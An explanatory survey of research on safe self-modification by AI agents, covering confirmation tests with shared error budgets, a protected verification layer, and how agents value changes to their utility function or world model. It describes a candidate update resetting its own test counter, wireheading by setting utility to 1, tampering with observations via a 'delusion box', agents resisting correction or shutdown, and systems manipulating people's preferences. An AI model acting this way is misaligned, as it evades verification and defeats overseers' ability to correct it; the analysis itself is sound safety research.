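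The theorem requires that, given everything that happened before test k, the test has at most an α_k chance of accepting a candidate that is no better than the current system. The probability of ever accepting a non-improving change is then at most δ, however many tests there are, because the α_k sum to at most δ. The tests don't need to be independent, and earlier results may influence the choice of candidate, but the agent has to freeze the candidate and fix α_k before it sees the new test data.

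As a corollary, if the system changes only through accepted candidates and the same U applies throughout, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change raises U, so U never falls.

The counter k includes all tests, even those the candidate failed. If a crash reset it to 1 before each test, every test would get an allowance of 0.025, and three tests would exceed the total budget of 0.05.

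Wu and colleagues don't claim that the statistics are new. They point out that Feng and colleagues' approval rule, with an unlimited window, already bounds the chance of any bad approval, as that rule defines "bad". Their own version requires a new system to do strictly better than the current one on a single score.

### The numerical experiment

Wu and colleagues needed a problem where they knew the true utility of every option, so that they could count mistakes exactly. They used a program that estimates the areas under 36 curves with Simpson's rule, which divides each curve into intervals and fits parabolas to them. The program can use 8, 12, 16, 24, 32, 48 or 64 intervals. Its utility is the share of the 36 areas that it estimates to within a permitted error.

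Each run starts at 16 intervals and lasts 40 rounds. In each round, a random proposal moves the setting one or two places along the list, and a quick screening compares the old and new settings on eight randomly drawn curves. If the new setting looks better, it gets a confirmation test on up to 1,024 more curves. The researchers simulated 2,000 runs for each of two permitted errors and compared four rules. One adopts anything that passes the screening, one allows a 5% error probability in every confirmation test, one uses the shrinking budget, and one rejects everything.

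| Permitted error | Rule | Runs with a non-improving change (95% interval) | Final utility | Paired observations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening only | 76.50% (74.59–78.31) | 75.82% | 320.0 |
| 0.001 | 5% in every test | 0.00% (0.00–0.19) | 77.68% | 2,634.3 |
| 0.001 | Shrinking budget | 0.00% (0.00–0.19) | 77.66% | 2,848.0 |
| 0.001 | Reject everything | 0.00% (0.00–0.19) | 47.22% | 0.0 |
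| 0.0001 | Screening only | 0.00% (0.00–0.19) | 60.96% | 320.0 |
| 0.0001 | 5% in every test | 0.00% (0.00–0.19) | 60.96% | 858.8 |
| 0.0001 | Shrinking budget | 0.00% (0.00–0.19) | 60.96% | 1,020.7 |
| 0.0001 | Reject everything | 0.00% (0.00–0.19) | 33.33% | 0.0 |

At the looser permitted error, screening alone accepted a non-improving change in 76.5% of the runs, and each of those runs included a change that made the program worse. The shrinking budget avoided this, but it needed 8.9 times as many observations and raised final utility by only 1.84 percentage points. A plain 5% test did equally well with less data, and at the stricter permitted error even screening alone made no mistakes. The experiment supports using a confirmation test but gives no reason to prefer a shared error budget to a separate 5% for each test.

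A second set of simulations, with artificial gains and losses, did show a difference. When every test used 5%, between 3.35% and 3.95% of runs contained a non-improving change, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% under the shrinking budget. Even the higher rates were far below the 64% worst case, partly because most useless candidates failed the screening and were never tested. Nearly all of the difference came from changes that had no effect, so the shrinking budget prevented very little harm. It also missed more improvements. In one setting where the largest available gain was 0.10, it accepted 0.32 real improvements per run, compared with 1.30 for the plain 5% test.

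Wu and colleagues also did one short run with a real learning system, an image classifier. In the first test, a candidate trained further at a lower learning rate beat the current classifier by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 paired draws and replaced it. The next candidate had looked 0.4 points better during development but scored 0.016 points worse in the test, so the current classifier stayed. Two tests can't show whether the error rate stays low over a long sequence. The certificate also covers only the trained classifier, not the lower learning rate as a rule for future training. Certifying the rule would require scores from many new training runs.

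The revised paper doesn't count some adoptions from earlier experiments as certified because their plotted lower bounds are below zero. These include adoptions in experiments with a simulated lunar lander and a small image benchmark.

### How much evidence each test needs

A paired observation scores the candidate and the current system on the same randomly drawn task and takes the difference, which lies between −1 and 1. The simplest valid test fixes the number of observations n in advance and accepts the candidate if the average difference is greater than √(2·ln(1/α_k)/n). If the true gain is μ, the test accepts with probability at least 1 − β whenever

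n > (2/μ²) · ( √ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β) )²

Here β is the miss rate, the chance of rejecting a real improvement of that size. Take a true gain of 0.05, a total budget of δ = 0.05 and β = 10%.

| Test number k | Allowance α_k | Sufficient number of paired observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | about 9,460 |
| 20 | 0.00012 | about 16,370 |

The twentieth test has an allowance 210 times smaller than the first but needs only 73% more data, because the required sample size depends on the logarithm of the allowance. The size of the true gain affects the sample size far more. With a true gain of 0.025, the first test would need about 37,800 observations, four times as many as before. Gains usually shrink as a system improves, which is the main reason late tests need so much data.

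An agent that can't collect more data for later tests will miss more and more improvements. Wu and colleagues calculated this for a true gain of 0.10 and at most 512 observations, each either +1 or −1. The confirmation test from their simulations, which can stop early, detects the gain 28.7% of the time when its allowance is 0.05, but only 4.6% of the time at the tenth test under the shrinking budget. No valid test could raise that above 14.6% with the same allowance and amount of data.

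If the cap on observations is never lifted, the agent will, with probability 1, accept only a finite number of changes, even if real improvements remain available. Wu and colleagues prove this for observations that are either +1 or −1, and more generally for tests in which a limited amount of new evidence can favour improvement over no improvement only by a bounded factor. The proof doesn't give a useful estimate of when the agent stops accepting changes. It also doesn't cover agents that gather more evidence for each later test, or that have a valid way to share evidence between tests.

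### The protected verification layer

The theorem assumes that the agent can't alter the procedure that tests its changes. Wu and colleagues therefore let the agent modify its model, its training procedure or its task code, but not the evaluator, the access to the test data, the code that issues certificates or the record of the error budget. The last four make up a protected verification layer, which no candidate may bypass.

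Suppose the delivery agent proposes a software update that raises its return under E1 by 0.08 and also resets the test counter to 1. The test issues a certificate of improvement, which is true because it concerns only the return. But once the update is in place, the budget no longer limits the total chance of error. The test data would not reveal the problem, because resetting the counter doesn't affect any delivery.

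Changing the utility function U is a more basic problem, because a certificate compares two systems under one U and can't cover replacing U. Wu and colleagues therefore say that a certificate issued under the old rule does not authorise a change to the evaluation target or the verification layer. Such a change needs its own argument that the new tests are valid, and the errors already permitted still count against the total. Their method supports self-modification within these limits, but not an agent that freely rewrites its own verifier.

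### Guaranteed gains and drifting tasks

The corollary guarantees that utility won't fall, but doesn't specify how much it will rise. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a guaranteed gain for each step. A harness is the set of prompts, code, tools and control logic around a language model. In the paper's setting, the agent rewrites the harness while the model stays fixed. J(A) is agent A's expected reward, between 0 and 1, over the tasks that users bring.

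Their acceptance rule separates tasks the current agent fails from tasks it already handles. Suppose the agent fails 40% of tasks. A new harness adds at least 0.10 to J through those tasks and changes the expected reward on the other 60% by at most 0.05 on average. Even if that change is entirely a loss, J rises by at least 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.07. The rule then subtracts allowances for estimation error from this bound and accepts the harness only if the remainder, Δ_k, is positive.

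If the reward and the distribution of tasks stay fixed, these amounts add up:

J(A_K) − J(A_0) ≥ sum of Δ_k over all adopted changes

This holds with probability at least 1 minus the sum of the steps' error probabilities, even if the steps aren't independent. J can't exceed 1, so an agent that starts at 0.60 and requires a guaranteed gain of 0.02 per change can adopt at most 20 changes while the guarantee holds.

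In practice, the rule may accept very few changes. Cai and colleagues generated 288 harness modifications for a set of data-science programming problems. A modification met their target if it gained at least 0.05 through failed tasks and changed the rest by at most 0.50 on average. Repeated runs on separate tasks suggested that 26% to 39% of the modifications met the target, depending on how the agent had generated them. With 48 validation tasks in each setting, the rule accepted two modifications. The researchers later confirmed, at 95% confidence, that one rejected modification improved overall performance on the separate tasks by at least 0.055.

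A certified gain doesn't guarantee further gains either. Cai and colleagues construct two cases with the same agent, tests and first accepted improvement. The improved agent finds another improvement in one case but never does in the other.

When the distribution of tasks drifts, the theorem makes a deduction. Let η_k be the total variation distance between the task distributions at steps k and k + 1, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of tasks. Writing J⁽ᵏ⁾ for the expected reward under the distribution at step k, the bound becomes

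J⁽ᴷ⁾(A_K) − J⁽⁰⁾(A_0) ≥ (sum of Δ_k over adopted changes) − (sum of η_k over all K steps)

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so shifting 1% of the probability to other tasks can lower the expected reward by at most 0.01. This deduction applies at every step, even when the agent adopts nothing. Ten adopted changes with a guaranteed gain of 0.02 each add up to 0.20, but a drift of 0.01 at each of 30 steps subtracts 0.30. Under the theorem, the expected reward can therefore still fall by up to 0.10, even though every change was an improvement on the tasks at the time it was adopted.

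The agent can also cause the drift. For example, if a delivery company becomes faster, customers may start sending it more fragile or urgent parcels. Cai and colleagues also add a deduction for this response, but the agent needs a limit on the response in advance to use the deduction when deciding on a change, because data collected after the change arrive too late.

A fixed but inaccurate reward function is less of a problem than one that drifts. Suppose the reward differs from what the designers want by at most ε for every task and outcome. Cai and colleagues show that the true gain over the whole sequence is at least the measured gain minus 2ε, regardless of the number of changes, because the intermediate agents' scores cancel out. With ε = 0.01, the deduction after 30 changes is 0.02. If the agent switched to a different reward function at each change, each accurate to within ε, the intermediate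 scores would no longer cancel, and the same argument would require a deduction of 0.02 for every change, or 0.60 in total.

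## Changing the utility function

The sums in the previous section work because every intermediate policy has only one score. If the agent changes its utility function between two tests, the policy in the middle has two scores, and they don't cancel.

Suppose the delivery agent moves from P0 to P1 under E1, which subtracts two points for each damaged parcel. It then replaces E1 with E2, which counts only on-time deliveries, and moves from P1 to P2.

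| Step | Evaluator in use | Score under that evaluator | Score under E1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 to P1 | E1 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| P1 to P2 | E2 | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.58 to 0.35 |

Both tests give the right answer, and each step is an improvement under the evaluator in use at the time, but P2 scores 0.15 lower than P0 under E1.

Under any one evaluator, "no worse than" is transitive, so if P1 is no worse than P0 and P2 is no worse than P1, then P2 is no worse than P0. Two evaluators define two different relations, so if P1 is no worse than P0 under E1 and P2 is no worse than P1 under E2, it does not follow that P2 is no worse than P0 under either evaluator. The E1 score could also have gone up. If P2 damaged 10% of its parcels instead of 25%, it would score 0.65 under E1, and its E2 score would still be 0.85.

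### How much one step can lose

Write ρ₁(π) and ρ₂(π) for the return of policy π under E1 and E2, and D(π) = ρ₂(π) − ρ₁(π) for their disagreement about that policy. Since ρ₁(π) = ρ₂(π) − D(π) for every policy,

ρ₁(P2) − ρ₁(P1) = [ρ₂(P2) − ρ₂(P1)] − [D(P2) − D(P1)]

The change in the E1 score equals the change in the E2 score minus the change in D, the disagreement between them. In the delivery example, D is twice the damage rate, so D rises from 0.12 for P1 to 0.50 for P2, an increase of 0.38. The step from P1 to P2 raises the E2 score by 0.15, so it changes the E1 score by 0.15 − 0.38 = −0.23.

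Only the change in D from one policy to another matters. If E2 were E1 plus one point per parcel, D would be 1 for every policy, and the two evaluators would rank every pair of policies the same way.

If the two evaluators differ by at most ε on every policy the agent can reach, D lies between −ε and ε, so it can rise by at most 2ε in one step. By the identity, a step that is no worse under E2 loses at most 2ε under E1.

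Losses add up if the agent replaces its evaluator repeatedly, as they did with the switching reward functions in the previous section. If each new evaluator is within ε of the one before, the total loss under E1 is at most 2ε times the number of replacements.

The bound depends on how the designers scale the scores. In the delivery example, D is 0.10 for P0, 0.12 for P1 and 0.50 for P2, so ε is 0.50 and the bound allows a loss of up to 1.00. Subtracting 0.30 from every E2 score leaves the ranking unchanged but reduces ε to 0.20 and the bound to 0.40. If we also count the certified gain of 0.15, the loss can be at most 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25, close to the true loss of 0.23.

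ε is hard to know because it covers every reachable policy, including those the agent has never run. A company that compared the evaluators on P0 and P1 would find disagreements of 0.10 and 0.12. It might conclude that the evaluators differ by little more than a constant, which would be badly wrong for P2. Searching for a new policy makes this problem worse, because an agent that looks for high scores under E2 will tend to find policies that E2 overrates, which are the ones with a large D.

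If the agent can still calculate scores under E1, it doesn't need ε. It can score P2 under E1 directly and reject it, because 0.35 is less than 0.58. The bound would be most useful when the old utility function is gone or impractical to consult, as when it consisted of careful human judgements, but in those cases nobody can easily measure D either.

### How the new guarantee blocks repair

Suppose the company notices the broken parcels and submits P1 as a candidate to the agent, which now runs P2 under E2. E2 scores P1 at 0.70 and P2 at 0.85, so a return to P1 counts as a deterioration. If the test has a tolerance of 0.02 and δ = 0.05, it will accept P1 at most 5% of the time, and more data would make the rejection more reliable. The same kind of guarantee that protected parcels under E1 now obstructs a return to the less damaging policy.

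A stored copy of P1 doesn't help if the agent restores it only when the current policy fails a test, because P2 passes every test under E2. The company could first reinstall E1 and then P1, but if the agent uses E2 to evaluate the consequences of that proposal, it will predict a fall from 0.85 to 0.70 and refuse.

Stopping the change before it happened would have been easier, but an ordinary policy test would have missed it. When the agent replaces E1 with E2, it is still driving according to P1, which still scores 0.58 under E1. The loss comes one step later, when the agent no longer uses E1. Testing the replacement requires predicting which policy the new utility function will lead to, and also having a utility function to score that policy.

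### Three ways to value a self-modification

Everitt and colleagues show that an agent's attitude to self-modification depends on how it makes these two choices. They define three value functions, each of which calculates the expected value of an action a after a history h:

- Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u_next(h′) + γ·V(h′, π) ]
- Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h′) + γ·V(h′, π) ]
- Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u_now(h′) + γ·V(h′, π_next) ]

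Here h′ is the history after the next observation, γ is the discount, π is the policy under evaluation, and V is the value of everything that follows. The agent has the utility function u_now, and its action installs u_next or a new policy π_next. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. The ignorant and realistic agents use their present utility function throughout. The ignorant agent assumes that π will choose all its later actions even if it replaces π, while the realistic agent predicts what the replacement will do.

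Consider a delivery agent that uses E1 and could adopt E2. The three calculations give different answers.

| Agent | Expected policy after adopting E2 | Utility function used to score it | Value of adopting E2 | Value of keeping E1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | P2 | E2 | 0.85 | 0.58 | Adopt E2 |
| Ignorant | P1 | E1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | Either |
| Realistic | P2 | E1 | 0.35 | 0.58 | Keep E1 |

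The hedonistic comparison is odd because it subtracts a score under one utility function from a score under another. Everitt and colleagues require all utilities to lie between 0 and 1. If we rescale E1 to fit, P1's score becomes 0.86 and the hedonistic agent keeps E1 after all, even though rescaling doesn't change E1's ranking. However, the agent can never do better than adopting a utility function that always equals 1.

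This is Theorem 14. A policy that always sets the utility function to 1 receives 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can receive more, because no step is worth more than 1. The result still holds if the agent correctly predicts how the modification will affect its actions. The chess agent that can set its own utility to 1 through a bug would therefore do so, and would then have no reason to play well. Everitt and colleagues describe a worst case in which the agent then cares only about surviving to enjoy its maximal utility, and could be hard to stop. It might instead not care whether anyone shuts it down.

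Theorem 15 concerns the ignorant agent, whose value function leaves the agent's successor out when predicting the future. This function gives the same value to two policies that differ only in which successor they install at one step. An optimal ignorant agent is therefore indifferent between successors and may install any of them, including a policy that damages the agent's circuits. Everitt and colleagues expect this behavior from agents whose designers assume that actions affect only the outside world.

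Theorem 16 is the positive result. If the agent's first policy is optimal under the realistic value function, then every later policy it installs will choose actions that are just as good, as measured by the first utility function. The proof goes one step at a time:

1. Assume that the policy in use at time t acts optimally.
2. Suppose it could install a successor that would act suboptimally after some possible observation.
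3. Keeping the original policy would do at least as well after every observation, and strictly better after that one.
4. The agent's beliefs give every observation a positive probability, so installing the successor has a strictly lower expected value.
5. An optimal policy doesn't choose an action with a lower value than another available action. It therefore won't install this successor, and the policy at time t + 1 also acts optimally.

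A realistic chess agent would thus not change its utility function. It would predict that a successor whose utility function gives every outcome the same value would have no reason to win, and that fewer wins would mean less utility under its current function. The designers therefore don't need to add a penalty for self-modification. Such a penalty might also rule out useful changes, such as code that makes the same choices faster.

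### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 16 gives a do-no-worse guarantee for self-modification with no tolerance and no chance of error, but only as judged by the agent's own beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong, a modification may still do harm in the true environment. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do. Everitt and colleagues suggest replacing this assumption with a general ability to learn about the consequences.

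The theorem covers only the actions the agent takes. A successor might act terribly in situations that the agent is certain not to reach under its present policy. This makes no difference within the model, but it could matter to an engineer who later moves the successor to another setting.

The first policy must also be exactly optimal, and a small departure from optimality can have large effects. Suppose each step is worth at most 1 and γ = 0.9, so the best possible value is 10. A successor that acts perfectly for 50 steps and then earns nothing forever lowers the value calculated today by only 0.9⁵⁰ × 10, or about 0.05. An agent that accepts any choice within 0.06 of the best could install this successor, and would lose the full 10 when step 50 arrived. If the agent had instead kept choosing afresh at each step, it could still have found a policy within 0.06 of the best at that point. Heavier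 discounting can bring the loss sooner. With γ = 0.5, the same agent could accept a successor that earns nothing after six steps.

Finally, the model assumes that observations and utilities don't depend on the modifications themselves. This rules out cases in which others can read the agent's utility function and respond to it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an agent might have an instrumental reason to change its utility function, for example to become better at cooperating or bargaining. Suppose a customer inspects the delivery agent's code and will send 150 parcels if it uses E1, but only 100 if it uses E2. An agent with E2 expects 85 on-time deliveries if it keeps E2 and drives according to P2, and 105 if it adopts E1 and drives according to P1. Judged by E2, its present utility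 function, it should therefore adopt E1.

### Earlier proofs and the problem of ties

Hibbard (2012) had already proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent also chooses an action and a next policy together, and evaluates both with its current utility function. He assumes a constant discount and an environment that can neither read nor write the agent's program, and he adds a rule that the agent changes its policy only if the new one is strictly better.

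Under these conditions, Hibbard proves that the agent never changes its policy. If another policy were strictly better, it would have to be strictly better after some observation, because of what it chooses at that point. But the original policy, by definition, makes the best available choice there, which is a contradiction.

The strict-improvement rule settles ties in favour of the status quo. Hibbard defends it by asking why an agent would modify itself for no gain, and the Gödel machine has the same requirement. Everitt and colleagues object that the proof shows only that a non-modifying optimal policy exists. Even an ignorant agent has such a policy, since it is indifferent between modifying itself and not. A designer wants to know that no optimal policy makes a harmful modification, and Theorem 16 proves this regardless of how the agent breaks ties.

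Hibbard compares his setup with an earlier one by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent's next program is the one with the highest value under a similar formula. They left open which program the agent should choose in a tie. In their companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau recall that an agent able to modify its code can become "mortal", because it can turn into something that no longer optimises its utility function.

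### Keeping the present utility function

These results suggest that an agent should use its current utility function to evaluate every change, including changes to that function. The delivery agent would then refuse to replace E1 with E2, and the chain of guarantees would still hold. This rule guarantees that the agent does no worse, but only as measured by the utility function it already has.

If the designers install E2 by mistake, the same rule leads the agent to keep it. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist correction when its initial utility function is wrong. The agent evaluates a correction just as it would a corruption, since both lead to a successor that pursues something else. The theorem that implies an agent with E1 will refuse to switch to E2 also implies the reverse.

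The problem also affects agents that are supposed to learn what people want. Suppose the company starts with E2 and plans to move towards E1 as customers complain about damage. A realistic agent predicts that this change will lower its utility under E2 by 0.15 per parcel, so it has a reason to modify itself to stop learning from complaints. It may also stop exploring, since trying random actions usually lowers expected utility under its current beliefs.

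One option is to put the learning inside the utility function. As Hibbard describes it, Daniel Dewey's design gives the agent a pool of possible utility functions and assigns each a probability based on what the agent has observed. The delivery agent's fixed rule might be "penalise damage as heavily as the complaints so far suggest". Complaints can then change how it drives without changing the rule. But the agent now has a reason to protect this rule, even if the rule is wrong. It might also gain by discouraging customers from complaining.

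Keeping the same utility function doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps doing what the designers intended, either. Everitt and colleagues point out that their result doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports a win. Ring and Orseau study this possibility with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. They argue that a reward-maximising agent will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. If the agent would earn an average reward of 0.5 out of 1 without the box, a two-thirds probability that the box exists is enough.

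Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code as well. In a simplified case, the only alternative to the original program is a "simpleton" that always sets its own reward to 0. The original program can use the box to get the maximum reward at every step, but only while its code survives, so its best strategy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. Ring and Orseau call most of their claims "statements" and support them with arguments instead of full proofs. If the argument is right, an agent could keep its utility function intact and still do nothing useful while resisting repair.

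### Whether the earlier or the later utility function should judge

The rule also assumes that today's utility function has more authority than tomorrow's. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) question this assumption for human preferences in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend the Markov decision process so that a person's reward function can change over time, partly in response to what an AI system does. The same action can then have different values depending on which version of the person evaluates it.

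In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob in his natural state would never want this, even if he later came to believe in conspiracies, but once he believes in them he would always want it, even if he later lost the belief. No policy is best under both the reward function he starts with and the one he acquires, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case "normatively ambiguous".

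Scoring each step by Bob's preferences at that step rewards the system for changing him. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so influencing him produces a net gain from the third step. The hedonistic agent has much the same incentive, though it changes its own utility function rather than a person's.

Using Bob's initial preferences avoids this if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a believer, the system will keep him a believer and draw him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again periodically may not help, because the system has kept him in a state where he gives the same answer. The company in the delivery example has the same problem when it asks an agent with E2 to approve restoring E1.

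Serving a person's initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that those preferences stay stable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to become a poet, but he would come to hate it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he then loses 10 points per step by his new preferences.

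Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | How it scores the system's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step | Rewards influence that makes people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By the person's preferences at the end | Ignores objections the person had before the influence |
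| Initial reward | By the person's preferences at the start | Can lock those preferences in |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the system may not alter the natural course of preferences | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | By present preferences, one step ahead | Can still reward influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
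| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose that set |
| ParetoUD | By all reachable preferences, none of which may rate the result below inaction | Often permits only inaction |

They also argue that the mathematics can't always identify the right judge. With the same numbers but a different story, the influence in Bob's example can seem desirable. The same problem arises for a self-modifying agent. If the delivery agent acquired E2 through a bug, there is little reason to give E2's scores any weight. If it acquired E2 because customers had come to care only about speed, there is more reason to use E2 than E1. The scores are the same in both cases, so a test based only on them can't distinguish a legitimate change from an illegitimate one.

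### Averaging over utility functions

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem for people. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, considers Aneri, who must choose between a conservation job and the police. The conservation job suits her present values quite well. Police work doesn't, but it would change her values until it suited them slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. If Aneri only wants her preferences satisfied at each moment, she should join the police. Pettigrew finds this principle too strong, because it would justify any change to values that are easier to satisfy. The constant utility function is the extreme case. But he also thinks that relying only on present values would make people parochial, because they could never rationally abandon them.

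He allows that some apparent changes of value are not real changes. Someone who likes lemon sorbet on Mondays and chocolate ice cream on Fridays can value enjoyment equally on both days. Similarly, an agent's designers can sometimes write a single utility function that rewards speed for urgent parcels and care for fragile ones. The agent then behaves differently as its orders change, but its evaluator stays the same, so the chain of guarantees holds.

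Another proposal is to consult second-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. Pettigrew objects that these may change along with the first-order ones. A person might want to remain childless and be glad to want that, then become a parent and be just as glad to want children. Adding a third level might only repeat the problem. An agent with a second utility function for judging its first would face the same difficulty if it could edit both.

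Pettigrew thinks that utilities are real mental states and that people have to work out how their values at different times should bear on a decision. He accepts that if utilities were just a summary of a person's choices, there would be nothing to work out, because the person's present utilities would already include however much they care about their future values. For a designed agent, someone has to decide how values at different times count and write the relevant term into the utility function.

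Asking people afterwards isn't a reliable test either. In a later article on nudges (small changes that steer people's choices), Pettigrew discusses L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein's concern that a person may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. An agent's approval of its new utility function is unreliable for the same reason, as P2's high score under E2 shows.

Pettigrew's solution is to decide using a weighted average of the utilities a person has at different times. If the delivery agent gives E1 weight w and E2 weight 1 − w, a policy's score is d − 2wb. P1 then scores higher than P2 when w is above about 0.39. As long as the weights stay fixed, the average is a single evaluator, and guarantees combine under it in the usual way.

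It is hard to choose the weights and to make the utilities comparable. If we rescale E1 to run from 0 to 1, as in the hedonistic example, the weight at which P1 overtakes P2 rises from 0.39 to 0.66. Pettigrew notes that a utility function represents the same values if we multiply it by a positive number or add a constant, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. But an average depends on the scales used, so someone has to fix them before the weights mean anything. An agent that could later edit the weights or the scales would again be changing its evaluator.

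### Requiring every utility function to agree

Carroll and colleagues' last objective avoids weights. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if it does at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here θ is a possible state of the person's mind, EU_θ is the expected total reward measured in that state, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, the ParetoUD objective picks one for which no other does at least as well under every reward function and better under at least one.

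For the delivery agent, we can replace inaction with P0 and use E1 and E2 as the two reward functions. P1 passes because it scores 0.58 against P0's 0.50 under E1, and 0.70 against 0.60 under E2. P2 fails under E1. Each comparison uses a single evaluator's scale, so we don't need to choose weights or convert one score into the other. If every step in a longer chain must pass under both E1 and E2, the intermediate scores cancel separately for each evaluator, so neither score can fall over the whole chain.

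However, this rule can leave the agent stuck. If the agent already runs P2 when the company introduces the rule, it can't return to P1, because P1 scores lower under E2. Adding more utility functions makes acceptable changes even rarer. If the company added one that counted only fuel consumption, and P1 used slightly more fuel than P0, an agent running P0 would have to keep it.

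## Changing the world model

The delivery agent can rank policies differently without any change to E1. Suppose the company retrains the simulator that predicts delivery and damage rates, and the predicted damage rate of P2 drops from 0.25 to 0.05. P2's predicted score under E1 rises from 0.35 to 0.75, so the agent switches to it.

P2 still earns 0.35 in reality. When only the world model changes, each policy keeps a single true return, so a chain of correct certificates can't end in a loss, although it could when E2 replaced E1. But the new model may lead the agent to issue incorrect certificates.

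### Free information

Some changes of belief have a do-no-worse guarantee. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility if the agent keeps its utility function and updates by conditionalisation. An agent that conditionalises on an observation e sets its new probability for each hypothesis to its old probability for that hypothesis given e.

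The proof is short. Let p(e) be the probability of observing e, and U(a|e) the expected utility of action a given e. An agent that doesn't look has to choose one action for every case, while an agent that looks can choose separately in each case:

- Without looking: max over a of [ sum over e of p(e)·U(a|e) ]
- After looking: sum over e of p(e)·[ max over a of U(a|e) ]

For each e, the best action given e does at least as well as any action fixed in advance, so the second line is never smaller than the first.

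Suppose the delivery van can take a mountain road, which yields 1 if clear and -1 if blocked, or a valley road, which always yields 0. The agent thinks the mountain road is clear with probability 0.6, and it can check a roadside camera before choosing.

| How the agent chooses | Average payoff if clear | Average payoff if blocked | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the mountain road without checking | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
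| Follows a camera that is always right | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Follows a camera that is right 80% of the time | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Reads the perfect camera backwards | 0 | −1 | −0.4 |

A poor camera does no harm. If it were right only 55% of the time, the agent would take the mountain road whatever the camera showed and still expect 0.2. A camera that is always wrong is worth 0.6 to an agent that knows this, because the agent can do the opposite of what the camera indicates.

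The successor in the last row receives perfect information but does worse than an agent with none. It has the same utility function as its predecessor, but it doesn't conditionalise on the camera's reading. It applies some other rule, which Good's theorem doesn't cover.

The theorem's guarantee also holds only on average over the agent's own beliefs, which is weaker than a guarantee about the true environment. A single observation can therefore still mislead the agent. With the 80% camera, there is a 12% chance that the road is clear but the agent stays in the valley. If the agent believes that the camera is right 80% of the time but it is actually right only 20% of the time, following it yields −0.2 on average.

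### Replacing the model

Training a simulator on different data does not generally produce the model the agent would get by conditionalising its old model on an observation, so the agent needs another way to judge the new simulator. It can treat the simulator as a person would treat an expert whose methods are partly opaque, and ask what it should now believe if it learned only which probabilities the simulator will give.

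In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed an answer for a person's own future opinions, the reflection principle. Write p_old for the agent's present probabilities and p_new for those it will have after the change. For any claim A, the principle requires

p_old( A | p_new(A) = t ) = t

If the agent learned only that it will later give rain a probability of 0.7, it should give rain 0.7 now. The backwards reader violates this rule, because if the present agent learned that its successor will be certain the road is clear, it would be certain the road is blocked.

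*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) applies the principle to all of the new model's probabilities at once. In that form, the principle implies a do-no-worse result much like Good's. If the present agent learned the new model's probabilities, whatever they were, it would adopt them and so agree about the best action. The agent therefore expects to do at least as well by letting the new model choose.

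But reflection is too strict. Suppose the new model will give a wet season a probability of 0.7 if one is coming and 0.4 if not. An agent that knows this and learns that the figure is 0.7 can be certain of a wet season, but reflection requires it to adopt 0.7. Dorst and colleagues would call the new model "modest", meaning that it isn't certain what its own probabilities are. A neural network that can't work out its beliefs from its weights might well be modest. Under reflection, an agent can't defer to such a model, however good the model's judgement.

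A popular repair is for the agent to adopt the new model's probabilities after conditioning them on what those probabilities are. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. Suppose a model assigns 0.8 to a dry season whenever a wet one is coming, and 0.8 to a wet season whenever a dry one is coming. Conditioning the model on which of these probabilities it assigns would give the right answer, so the model satisfies the repaired principle. But an agent that used the model's probabilities without this conditioning would lose every even bet on the season.

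### Trusting the new model to decide

Dorst and colleagues propose a condition between these two. An agent values another set of probabilities if, in every possible decision problem, it expects to do at least as well by letting those probabilities determine the choice as by choosing for itself now. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

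E_old[ X | E_new[X] ≥ t ] ≥ t

E_old and E_new are the agent's estimates under its present and new probabilities. Total trust requires that if the agent learns that the new model's estimate of X is at least t, its own estimate is then at least t too. The two estimates don't have to match, as reflection would require. Suppose the agent now gives the wet and dry seasons a probability of 0.5 each, while the new model will give wet 0.9 if the season is wet and dry 0.8 if it is dry. The agent then has total trust in the new model, even though reflection fails.

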